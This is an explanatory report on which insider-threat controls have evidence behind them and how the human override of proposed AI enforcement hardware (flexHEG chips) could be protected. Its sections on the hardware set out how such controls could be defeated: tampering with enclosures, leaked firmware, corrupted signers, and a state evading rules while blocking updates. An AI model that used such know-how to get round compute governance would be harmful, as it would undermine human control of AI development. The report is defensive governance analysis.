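# Which insider-threat controls work, and how to guard the human override of AI enforcement hardware

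## Insiders, the six controls and the override of AI enforcement hardware

An insider is a person whose job gives them trusted access that they could misuse, such as a bank cashier, a hospital pharmacist, a system administrator or an intelligence analyst with a security clearance. Most insiders never abuse their position. The few who do are hard to stop with locks and fences, because they have been given the keys and know the routines. Organisations therefore rely on controls, which are rules, checks or devices meant to prevent, detect or deter misuse. Six common controls are continuous evaluation of cleared staff, multi-party approval, job rotation, mandatory leave, audit logging and anonymous reporting channels.

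The same problem now comes up in AI governance. Researchers have proposed enforcement hardware, meaning chips or attached devices that block AI computation that breaks set rules. Such hardware would need an override that lets people change, suspend or lift the rules it enforces. Those people would be insiders with exceptionally valuable access.

### Prevention, detection and deterrence

A bank can prevent a cashier from stealing more than a set amount by capping the cash in each drawer and keeping the rest in a safe that only a manager can open. Detection means finding misuse that has already begun, such as when a colleague counts the drawer at closing time and finds it £200 short. Its quality depends on the share of thefts the bank finds and how long it takes to find them. Deterrence works when the cashier decides not to steal because they know about the count and expect to be caught and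 punished.

A closing count can both detect and deter theft, but a control can easily do one without the other. A count that cashiers don't know about doesn't deter them. A dummy camera may deter staff for as long as they believe it is real, but it will never detect anything.

The base rate is the share of people in a population who are misusing their access. If 2 of a bank's 1,000 cashiers steal, the base rate is 0.2%. A cash drawer can also come up short because someone miscounted, and an honest cashier who is suspected as a result is a false positive. When the base rate is this low, even a fairly accurate check can flag more honest people than thieves.

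### The six controls

Continuous evaluation, which the US government now calls "continuous vetting", means frequent automated record checks on people who already hold a clearance. Without it, an employer may learn little about a cleared person between background investigations. The checks reveal an arrest or sudden large debts sooner, so the employer can talk to the person or cut off their access before harm occurs.

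Multi-party approval is a rule that two or more people must consent to an action. When two must consent, it is called a two-person rule. For example, a bank vault may open only after two employees have each entered half of the combination. More generally, k of n authorised people or bodies must approve, where k is the quorum and each of the n is a signer. A would-be thief has to find a partner, and asking around for one is risky. Collusion, in which two or more people cooperate to defeat a control, gets around the rule. So does a common-cause failure, in which one event compromises several signers at once without any agreement between them, for example because they share an employer or run the same software.

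Job rotation moves people out of a sensitive post after a set time. The successor inherits the files and may notice what the predecessor hid, and someone who knows the move is coming has less time to build a corrupt relationship with a supplier or client. Mandatory leave works similarly over a shorter period. Someone else does the work while the absentee has no system access, so frauds that need regular attention to stay hidden can surface.

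An audit log is an organisation's record of who did what and when. It helps detect misuse only if a person or program reviews it, though it may deter staff who know that their actions are logged under their names. An anonymous reporting channel is a telephone line, web form or outside office where staff can report a colleague without giving their own names. It lets them report behaviour that logs don't capture, and the anonymity is meant to reduce their fear of retaliation.

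### How enforcement hardware would work

Training the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips from a highly concentrated supply chain, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats the chips as a natural basis for promises about AI development. Rival states are reluctant to open their AI programmes to one another, and an outside inspector they all accept would be extremely difficult to find. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes putting the inspection inside the chip's own housing, using a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the three-part series of reports that describes the device.

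In the basic design, a tamper-resistant enclosure holds an AI chip, all its memory, and a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign statements about what the AI chip has done.

Suppose the rule limits the computation used to train one model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Each guarantee processor tracks the operations on its own chip and exchanges signed and encrypted records with the others in the cluster. Together, the processors can then certify that training the model took fewer than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model.

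A flexHEG can stop there and only verify, or it can also enforce rules. To enforce them, the guarantee processor blocks any work that breaks the rules in its firmware, the low-level code built into the device. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a rule that any model above a given FLOP count must include particular safety features.

For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider it enough that the enclosure shows visible traces of tampering, since nobody could then open many devices unnoticed. Enforcement has to hold against an owner who doesn't mind being discovered and wants to free the chip from its rules. The enclosure therefore has sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in its walls, and a breach erases the secret keys and, if the designers choose, destroys the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne admit that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost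 per device that is hard to estimate.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms, describes another design, by James Petrie, that scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and needs a fresh cryptographic licence from time to time. When a licence runs out, the chip stops working properly. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The blocks are harder to protect than the guarantee processor because they have no common enclosure, but the guarantee processor is a single point of failure.

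All of this remains a proposal. The undated post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* reports that in November 2024 developers successfully demonstrated their early flexHEG prototype and flexHEG projects received about $4 million. But it describes the technology as not ready for deployment and reports no active flexHEG projects. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that relies on high-resolution power measurements, which can monitor a chip but do not by themselves stop it.

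In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", his category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. He also cites an estimate that on-chip FLOP counting would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips. Two recent papers concern verification. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used sensors on a real Nvidia H200 to check an operator's declared workloads against the current the chip drew. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a device that records a whole cluster's traffic. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* covers a family of processors with a protective sensor layer bonded to the back, which keeps the chip from starting after tampering. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. The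 layer protects the chip but does not enforce any rule about AI.

### Why people need an override

The rules will sometimes be wrong. The people who write them have to turn a policy into a computer program that sorts permitted from forbidden computation, for a technology that its developers do not fully understand. Some distinctions also cannot be detected on the chip. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Both the rule checks and the tamper sensors will also produce false positives, and Petrie and Aarne list keeping these rare among their design goals. When the hardware blocks legitimate work by mistake, somebody must be able to release it.

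The hardware's rules also go out of date. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the first firmware versions to have bugs, and they expect new evidence about risks to call for new restrictions. Better algorithms could also make training runs below an old FLOP limit dangerous. They therefore want every update to expire after perhaps three months, or one month in the early days. If a device's owner has not installed a newer update by then, the device locks down or falls back on a more restrictive set of basic rules. This keeps everyone on the current version, but if the people who must approve the next update cannot agree in time, every device could lock down at once, including any that critical services depend on. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose a separate power to extend the existing rules, which is also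 an override.

Repair is a more mundane reason for an override. Chips fail, and an enclosure that holds more of them will need repairs more often. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can reopen after sealing, with spare chips inside to cover failures. Where that is impractical, a technician's legitimate visit will trigger the tamper sensors much as an attack would, and someone will need the authority to suspend the response.

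Aarne and Petrie consider a version without the override, in which owners are free to decline updates. Owners would then accept only changes that suited them, so the rules could loosen over time but never tighten, and nobody could make an owner install a repair for a security flaw. This would protect against abusive rule-makers, but mistakes in the first version may stay in place for as long as the chips are in use.

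### Why its holders become targets

Good enclosures make attacks on the hardware slow and conspicuous. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If an attacker has slipped n compromised devices into production and inspectors sample a share p of the output, the chance that they examine at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance is 63% for 1,000 compromised devices and over 99% for 5,000. Larger schemes are therefore more likely to be discovered, assuming that inspectors can recognise a compromised device when they examine it.

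This calculation does not apply to improper use of the override, because one valid authorisation can reach every device that accepts it without anyone breaking an enclosure. The effects may also last, because Petrie and Aarne allow for updates that change the rules for accepting future updates. Someone who gets one bad change through could use it to decide who approves the next. An adversary has more to gain from targeting the people who can change the hardware's rules as the hardware gets better at resisting physical attack.

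Whoever controls the override can benefit from either loosening or tightening the rules. Lifting a rule lets the beneficiary train or deploy what others may not. Tightening a rule, or refusing to approve a renewal, can disable a rival's chips, and Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one party this power. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse combination, in which a state secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips and then blocks every change that would bind it again. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept he originated, Davidad lists availability with confidentiality and integrity among the properties the hardware must secure. An override that can switch chips off therefore needs as much protection as one that can lift their restrictions.

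An adversary can bribe a signer, threaten the signer or the signer's family, or deceive the signer about what the approval will do. These call for different defences. Deterrence works on people who are weighing a choice, so it applies most directly to bribery. It is weaker against a threat that frightens the signer more than punishment does, and it does not work on someone who honestly believes the request is legitimate. The engineers who write the updates, the technicians who service the enclosures and the factory staff who make the parts are insiders too, which is why Aarne and Petrie want background checks on workers at every production site. Petrie and Aarne note that in one variant of the enclosure, a single rogue employee of the chip manufacturer could leak firmware that would unlock all of an attacker's devices.

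The six controls come from banks, armed forces and intelligence agencies, which were dealing with corruptible, frightened and gullible insiders long before anyone thought about AI chips. This report asks how much each control adds to detection and deterrence, judging by audits, experiments and recorded cases. It then uses the answers to ask how the override of AI enforcement hardware should be built, run and tested so that no small group can misuse it.

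## How to judge whether a control works

A bank manager who introduces surprise counts of the cash drawers wants to know how many thefts the counts uncover and how many they deter. To answer exactly, the manager would need to know how many thefts went unnoticed and how many would have happened without the counts, and no bank has either number. Researchers have to estimate both, and some of their methods are much more reliable than others.

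### Grades of evidence

A randomised trial gives the most reliable estimate. A bank with 200 branches could pick 100 at random for surprise counts and leave the other 100 as they are. Because the choice is random, the branches in the two groups should be similar in size, management and honesty, so the counts are the most likely cause of any large difference between the groups. The bank also needs a measure of theft that doesn't depend on the counts, such as a full check of every branch's books at the end of the year. It can then measure detection by the share of thefts that the counts had already caught, and deterrence by how many fewer thefts took place in the branches with counts.

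Trials of deterrence need many people because misuse is rare. If 0.2% of cashiers steal and cash counts halve that rate, a bank would need about 23,500 cashiers in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the effect from chance. Detection is easier to test, because a bank can plant a known number of false entries in its books and see how many the reviewers find. This doesn't measure deterrence, though, and a real thief may hide the traces better than a tester does.

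When researchers can't assign a control at random, they look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event determines who gets it. For example, a regulator might require surprise counts in one region a year before another. If theft in the two regions would otherwise have followed the same course, the difference in theft during that year is the effect of the counts. Researchers can show that this assumption is plausible, but they can't prove it. A natural experiment can in principle measure effects on both detection and deterrence, but researchers often have only the recorded cases, which mix the two.

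Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a related method on 993 Israeli firms in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. All the firms knew about a government cybersecurity directive from June 2017, and 384 said they had implemented it in full. In an official survey in 2020 and 2021, the firms reported which of 20 precautions they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyber attack in the previous 12 months. In a simple comparison, firms with more precautions had more incidents, because firms often buy protection after an attack and attractive targets protect themselves more.

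To get around this, the researchers used the directive as an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many precautions a firm takes but should not affect attacks in any other way. Firms that had fully implemented the directive used 15.8 precautions on average, and 42% of them had an incident. The others used 14.7, and 49% had an incident. After adjusting for size, industry and use of online services, Gandal and colleagues attribute the lower risk to the additional precautions. They estimate that for the most exposed large firms, adopting six basic precautions cuts the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

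That is a large effect to infer from a difference of about one precaution and seven percentage points. A firm that works through more than 140 pages of official guidance probably also has more careful staff, and the estimated effect of the precautions includes whatever that care achieves. The survey also covered cyber attacks in general, not insider attacks specifically. Still, the sign of the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for timing, which is a good reason to distrust raw comparisons.

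Most of the evidence on insider controls comes from raw comparisons of known cases. Investigators collect discovered frauds or leaks and compare cases where a control was in place with cases where it wasn't. These comparisons can suggest which controls find misuse sooner, but they can't show what share of misuse a control finds, because the undiscovered cases are missing. They also reveal very little about deterrence, because a person who decides not to steal never becomes a case.

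Researchers can also study deterrence through surveys of intentions, which ask staff what they would do in an imagined situation. These surveys can show whether people who know about a control say they are less willing to break the rules, but not whether the control detects violations.

The weakest evidence is an audit that establishes only that a control exists, such as a written policy or enabled logging. Such an audit can usefully reveal that a control is missing, but it can't show whether an existing control detects or deters anything. *A Survey of Methods for Detecting Intentional Insider Threats Against Digital Systems* (Bridgeman, 2021) reproduces IBM survey data in a table titled "Tools and Activities That Reduce Insider Threats". The table lists the percentage of 204 organisations that used each tool, from 55% for user training down to 38% for network traffic intelligence. It has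 no figures on whether the tools reduced insider threats, and all 204 organisations had experienced insider incidents.

How an organisation runs a control may matter more than whether it has one, according to *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security measures at real organisations. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from an app, cut the risk of compromise by 99% among individual Microsoft accounts. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in insurance claims. The review suggests that organisations may lose some of the benefit when they roll it out to everyone, although Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers.

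### The fraud examiners' data

The largest collection of known insider cases is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Occupational fraud is fraud by people against the organisation they work for. Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked its certified examiners to describe the largest occupational fraud each had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses, and these came from 143 countries and territories.

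The median loss was $104,000, and the median time to detection was 12 months. ACFE also asked which of 18 controls each victim organisation had in place when the fraud occurred, and compared the medians with and without each control. The table shows the results for six controls. Management review means that managers check accounts and transactions, and proactive data monitoring means searching records for suspicious patterns before anyone raises an alarm.

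| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
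| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 months | 17 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 months | 12 months |

Job rotation and mandatory leave share a row because ACFE asked about them together, so its data don't separate the two. ACFE mostly describes the gaps as associations, but it states once that the average control reduced losses by more than a third.

### Why the gaps are not effects

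Treating the gaps as effects of the controls gives absurd results. If each of the 18 controls independently cut losses by the full gap, a fraud that costs $200,000 in an organisation with none of them would cost less than $40 in one with all of them.

The main reason is that organisations with one control tend to have others, so any benefit they get appears in every row. Among victim organisations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline, 52% surprise audits and 32% job rotation or mandatory leave. Among smaller ones, the shares were 24%, 16% and 8%. ACFE compares the raw medians without adjusting for the other controls or the kind of organisation.

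Statisticians call this problem confounding. A third factor goes along with both the control and the outcome, and makes the control look responsible. Organisation size alone can't explain the difference here, since the median loss varied only from $100,000 to $126,000 between size groups. Competent managers, a decent budget or a strict regulator are more likely explanations. In banking and financial services, for example, the median fraud lasted 8 months, the same as at organisations with job rotation or mandatory leave. If banks use mandatory leave more than other employers do, some of the shorter duration credited to it may come from other ways banks watch their money.

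Codes of conduct are the clearest example of a control that may not have caused the lower losses that go with it. Victims with a code had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $200,000 for those without. Telling staff not to steal is unlikely to halve the amount taken by people who steal anyway. Only 12% of victims lacked a code, and an organisation that hasn't written one probably neglects other things too. Employee support programmes, which typically offer counselling and similar help, also went with 36% lower losses, slightly more than the 33% for hotlines. Yet frauds lasted a median of 12 months whether or not the victim had a support programme.

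Security researchers face the same problem. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites data on organisations whose files criminals had locked for ransom. Of those with multi-factor authentication (a second login check), 69% paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help anyone restore locked files, so the likely explanation is that organisations with better security in general both adopt it and recover more easily.

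ACFE avoids one mistake by asking which controls victims had at the time of the fraud. Four in five victims changed their controls afterwards, and their median loss was $120,000, compared with $50,000 for those that changed nothing. If examiners had listed the controls in place after the investigation, they would have linked many new controls to the larger losses. The examiners expected 98% of the changes to be at least somewhat effective, but nobody has checked whether they were.

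Comparing victims can also hide a real benefit, because the data include only organisations where somebody discovered a fraud. Suppose a control prevents three out of four frauds and leaves the rest unchanged. The few victims that had the control would have the same median loss and duration as the victims that didn't, so the control would look useless.

Better detection can distort the medians too. Suppose two organisations each suffer five frauds, costing $10,000, $20,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000. One has no surprise audits and finds only the three largest, so its median loss is $200,000. The other has surprise audits and finds all five, so its median loss is $100,000. The audits appear to have halved the losses, although the thieves took the same amount from both organisations. Asking each examiner for the largest case probably weakens this bias, because many small frauds never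 enter the data. It may also create a bias in the other direction, since an examiner at an organisation that finds many frauds picks the largest from a longer list.

Even a real fall in losses could mean either that the organisation stopped frauds earlier or that the frauds were smaller from the start. Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives a rough monthly loss, which helps tell the two apart. Frauds cost about $9,250 a month with surprise audits and about $9,310 without. The thieves took money at about the same rate but for half as long, which fits earlier detection. With job rotation or mandatory leave, frauds were shorter and also cost less per month, about $8,100 compared with $10,700 without. With whistleblower rewards, frauds were shorter but cost more per month, $12,500 compared with $9,000, which is why their row shows a clear gap in duration and hardly any in losses.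 These comparisons don't establish that the controls caused the differences. Frauds by ordinary employees last a median of 8 months and frauds by owners and executives 23 months, so a group with fewer executives would show shorter frauds and smaller losses whatever its controls.

ACFE has a fair reply to some of this. Its examiners worked on the cases themselves, and it has seen the same patterns over thousands of investigations since 1996. No laboratory can reproduce the situation of a trusted manager who steals for more than a year and risks a career and possibly prison. Hypothetical tests also have problems. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Such et al., 2019) assessed Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures, on the networks of four imaginary companies. The measures fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the vulnerabilities affecting them. But the assessment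 assumed that companies install security updates promptly, which they often don't, and it drew the vulnerabilities at random, while real attackers choose the ones that suit them.

Real cases are therefore the better guide to how frauds run and how they come to light. For example, the examiners named the bypassing of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, which a checklist of controls would not have revealed. But collecting more cases only reduces the role of chance. If the method leaves out undiscovered and prevented frauds, every edition will omit them. The table makes it plausible that management review, data monitoring and surprise audits help organisations find fraud sooner, because all three involve somebody actively looking for it and frauds were much shorter in organisations that had these controls. It doesn't establish how much sooner, and it provides almost no evidence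 about deterrence.

### Intentions and acts

People who decide against misuse leave no case file, so some researchers ask them directly. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. They tested an idea from criminology, that staff who know about a control should expect more certain or more severe punishment and so be less inclined to misuse the company's systems. The answers fitted this idea for security policies, security training and computer monitoring. The expected severity of punishment mattered more than its certainty, and the influence of both varied with the respondent's moral standards.

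In *Misuse of Information Systems*, D'Arcy reports a related survey of working adults taking evening classes at two American universities in 2004 and 2005. He gave them descriptions of misuse and asked about their own intentions and how certain and severe they expected the punishment to be. Of 356 people, 252 returned the questionnaire. In this group, people who expected punishment to be more certain reported lower intentions to misuse systems, as did people who expected it to be more severe.

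What people say they intend to do on a questionnaire differs widely from what they do. A respondent in an evening class isn't facing a debt collector and hasn't been offered a bribe, and may misjudge how either would feel. Someone who is prepared to steal also has a reason to deny it. And since the same questionnaire covers awareness, fear of punishment and intentions, the answers may be correlated simply because conscientious people read the security policy, expect strict enforcement and dislike misuse.

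The sample is also a poor guide to serious abuse. If 0.2% of staff steal, a group of 269 would usually contain at most one thief, and quite possibly none, so almost all the answers come from people who would never steal. The answers may be a better guide to minor misuse, such as looking up a record out of curiosity, which tempts many more people.

D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta provide reasonable support for telling staff about monitoring, because their results link awareness of it to the expectation of punishment. Their finding on severity is a weak basis for preferring harsher penalties to better detection. To support that preference, researchers would need to follow the same people afterwards and compare their answers with their conduct, for example in audit logs.

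### Why a better control can raise the number of incidents

The number of recorded incidents is the number of acts of misuse multiplied by the share that the organisation detects. Suppose employees steal from a warehouse 20 times a year and the managers detect a quarter of the thefts, so they record 5. A better control then deters 4 thefts a year and detects half of the remaining 16, so the managers record 8. Theft has fallen by 20%, but recorded theft has risen by 60%, and a manager who looks only at the records will conclude that the control has failed.

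The opposite mistake, treating any fall in recorded incidents as success, is just as easy to make. An organisation that closes its hotline or stops reading its logs will probably record fewer incidents.

Organizations often buy protection after an attack. This distorted the raw Israeli figures, and it strengthens the false link between controls and incidents. In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics can make security spending, and even installing updates, appear to increase the rate of compromise. Gandal and colleagues cite two studies of American hospitals that illustrate why. Angst and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated investments made before a breach from those made after one, and found that hospitals that invested early were less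 likely to have a breach later.

Incident counts also depend on how a survey defines an incident. The Israeli survey counted any attack that a firm had to handle, including unsuccessful attempts. A firm with good monitoring will notice attempts that a careless firm misses, so it can report more incidents even if fewer attackers get in.

An organisation can separate deterrence from detection by keeping one method of looking for misuse constant. If auditors examine the same number of randomly chosen transactions in the same way every year, a fall in what they find is more likely to reflect a real fall in misuse. Recording when each fraud began also helps, because a new control may at first uncover old frauds, but if it deters people, fewer new ones should start after that. Counts for the most recent years will be incomplete, because the median fraud in ACFE's data ran for a year before detection.

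Counting incidents is least informative for powers that people rarely use, such as the override of AI enforcement hardware. If its operators record no abuse in 100 uses, the true rate of abuse could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), assuming they detect every abuse. If they detect only half, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

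## Continuous evaluation of cleared staff

Continuous evaluation looks at a person's life outside the job for events such as an arrest or large unpaid debts, which may come before misuse or have nothing to do with it. Most other controls look for misuse in the work itself, such as a cash drawer that comes up short or an unexplained payment. By December 2024, the US government had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders in continuous evaluation, according to Defense One (2025).

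### From enrolment to a decision

An agency enters its cleared staff in a computer system that frequently checks them against criminal, financial and travel records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which performs about 95% of federal background investigations, has one called Mirador. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances across the government, offers another. When the system finds a record that meets preset rules, it alerts the agency's security officials, according to *Personnel Vetting* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

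People handle the rest of the process. An official checks that the record belongs to the clearance holder and not to a namesake, finds out whether the agency already knew about it, and judges whether it is serious. If it might be, someone asks the clearance holder to explain it, and an investigator may open a case. The agency can then close the matter, help the person (by finding them a debt adviser, for example), suspend their access while it learns more, or revoke the clearance.

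Agencies used to repeat the background investigation at fixed intervals. A federal statute on the US government's GovInfo site sets these at 5 years for a Top Secret clearance, 10 years for Secret and 15 for Confidential. Between investigations, agencies relied mainly on staff to report their own problems. Suppose police arrest an analyst with a Secret clearance two years after her last investigation. If she doesn't report it, her employer may not find out for another eight years.

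Two kinds of case persuaded officials that the gap was dangerous. In 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor who had got his job on the basis of an existing clearance, carried out a mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard. Federal News Network reports that since his last background investigation he had been involved in several firearms incidents and been disciplined for misconduct.

The other cases involve spies. *Seven (Science-Based) Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) draws on decades of research at the US defence department's personnel security research centre, which Lang directs. Some convicted spies told the authorities they had seen the five years between investigations as an opportunity to misbehave. Some of them spied more intensively during that time and planned to leave the government before the next investigation.

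These spies evidently planned around reinvestigation, which is modest evidence that an expected check can influence even determined offenders. Continuous evaluation removes the predictable gap between checks, but only for conduct that leaves a record, and handing over secret documents doesn't create an entry in a credit file or court register.

The change is now almost complete. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council is the group of senior officials in charge of reforming federal vetting.

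### What the checks find

The best-known test of continuous evaluation was a pilot described in the council's *Suitability and Security Processes Review* (2014). The defence department ran automated checks on 3,370 Army service members, civilian employees and contractors. According to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014), the checks found unreported derogatory information on 21.7% of them, or about 730 people. About 100 people, or 3% of those checked, had problems serious enough for the Army to suspend or revoke their clearances.

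The pilot shows that self-reporting had missed a lot. It doesn't show what the automated checks missed, because nobody appears to have investigated the same 3,370 people by another method. It also can't show how many of the 100 would have misused their access if they had kept it.

A first search of this kind finds everything that has built up since the last investigation, while later searches find only what is new. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for late 2025 gives an average of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or about 4.5 a year. At that rate, 21.7 alerts per hundred people would take nearly five years to accumulate. The comparison is rough, since the pilot counted people and DCSA counts alerts, and the two may have set different thresholds. But it is consistent with the Army having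 collected several years of old problems at once. An organisation that introduces continuous evaluation should therefore expect findings to fall after the first round, and shouldn't mistake this fall for deterrence.

DCSA also estimates that continuous vetting identifies problematic behaviour an average of three years earlier in high-risk positions, which include those with Top Secret clearances, and seven years earlier in moderate-risk positions, which include those with Secret clearances. These figures are surprisingly large, because if problems begin at random times and reinvestigations happen on schedule, the average wait for the next reinvestigation is half the interval, or two and a half years for Top Secret and five for Secret. Late reinvestigations could explain part of the difference, and GAO reported in 2017 that agencies were behind with them. The council doesn't explain how DCSA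 made the estimate. Continuous vetting almost certainly reveals problems years earlier, but the exact number is uncertain.

An early alert is useful only if somebody follows it up promptly. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of alerts waiting for a follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that DCSA has had difficulty contacting some of the people who trigger alerts. It also reports that about 948,000 of those enrolled, roughly a quarter, work for private contractors. A security official may find it harder to speak privately with another organisation's employee than with a colleague in the same office.

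The council reports that agencies had enrolled 78% of the whole vetted workforce by June 2026. National security staff had been enrolled earlier. Among people in "non-sensitive public trust" jobs, whose misuse could damage confidence in the government but not national security, enrolment rose from 35% to 54% in one quarter. The original target was to enrol all of them by September 2025.

In June, the Performance Accountability Council kept its rating for the goal of managing risk at "poor", citing delays to improvements in continuous vetting. It had lowered the rating from "fair" the quarter before because adoption was too slow. National security staff are still on an intermediate version of the service, and their move to the full version, planned for fiscal year 2028, depends on new computer systems. The rating mostly measures whether agencies deliver the programme on time, so it doesn't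 show how well the checks detect misuse.

### Why an alert rarely points to a spy

Debts and arrests are far more common than spying. Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, 10 of whom are spies. At DCSA's rate, continuous evaluation would produce about 450 new alerts a year. If half of the spies triggered one alert each, 5 alerts would concern spies and 445 would concern loyal people with debts or an arrest. Only about 1 alert in 90 would point to a spy, and the other five spies would trigger no alerts.

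The ratio is far worse for the federal programme. Lang's centre has studied more than 200 convicted spies over more than 70 years, or about three a year. At DCSA's rate, four million people would generate about 180,000 alerts a year. Even if every convicted spy had triggered an alert, there would be about 60,000 alerts for each of them. Many spies may never be tried, but if there were a hundred times as many as the convictions suggest, there would still be 600 alerts for each one.

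Polygraphs, which some agencies use as a more direct test, have the same difficulty. Suppose the agency with 10,000 staff tests everyone, and the polygraph flags 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. These rates are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The test would flag 8 of the 10 spies and about 500 honest people, so fewer than 2% of the people flagged would be spies.

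The general formula needs only three quantities. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of spies that the test flags and *f* the share of honest people that it flags, then the share of flagged people who are spies is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.8, the test could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,250 honest people if at least half of those it flags are to be spies. The examiner can reduce false positives by requiring a stronger reaction before flagging anyone, but more spies will then pass.

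Checks work better in sequence. If the agency gives the same test only to the people behind the 450 alerts, it flags 4 of the 5 spies and about 22 of the 445 others. About 15% of those flagged are then spies, which is enough to justify a careful investigation but far too low to justify punishing anyone. This assumes that the test is as accurate among people with debts and arrests as among everyone else, and it still misses the five spies who never triggered an alert. In a small group, such as a dozen people who sign for an override, DCSA's rate would produce about one alert every two years, so each could be investigated thoroughly.

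The arithmetic applies when officials treat alerts as evidence of spying, which they don't have to do. An alert about a debt is usually accurate, but it becomes a false positive when an official reads it as a sign of disloyalty. An agency will be wrong about nearly all of the 450 people if it treats them as suspects, and will make far fewer mistakes if it asks whether they need help.

The records also cover only some of the reasons people spy. Lang mentions spies who developed financial needs, severe grievances or divided loyalties after they were hired. Financial needs may appear in a credit file, at least until a foreign intelligence service starts paying the spy's bills. A grievance against a supervisor or a growing sympathy for another country usually leaves no trace in court or credit records. Foreign travel may be a sign of divided loyalties, but millions of people go abroad for innocent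 reasons.

### The case for early warning

Defenders of continuous evaluation can accept all of this, because they argue that people change after they get the job, not that an alert identifies a spy. Of the more than 200 convicted spies in Lang's data, all but Ana Montes appear to have entered government service without intending to betray it. The initial investigators didn't necessarily make a mistake about the others, who had not yet planned to spy.

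Checks before hiring have a similar record in ordinary business. In data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), 88% of the pre-hire background checks on people who later committed fraud had come back clean. In the other 12%, the employer found a concern and hired the person anyway.

ACFE's cases leave out applicants whom employers turned away after a bad check, so the 88% doesn't prove that pre-hire checks are useless. How much an employer learns from a clean check also depends on how many honest employees have one. If 95% did, a clean check would reduce the odds that someone is a future offender by only about 7%, and the employer would have good reason to keep checking after the person starts work.

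According to Lang, spying is also the least frequent kind of harm insiders cause. Most incidents come from people who are careless, overloaded or impatient with security rules. A clearance is a judgment that someone is reliable, so a serious drug problem or a violent assault can be relevant even if the person has no thought of spying. If officials in the Navy Yard case had known earlier about the firearms incidents, they would have had a reason to review the gunman's access, though it is impossible to know whether they would have acted on it.

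The cost argument is fairly strong. A computer can compare millions of names with new records at little extra expense per person, and agencies no longer have to reinvestigate everyone, including the large majority with nothing to report. In the Defense One article, David Cattler, then DCSA's director, cited "cost avoidance" as one of the programme's benefits. But the people who follow up alerts are expensive, and the queue of 27,000 cases suggests that automating the checks has created work for them.

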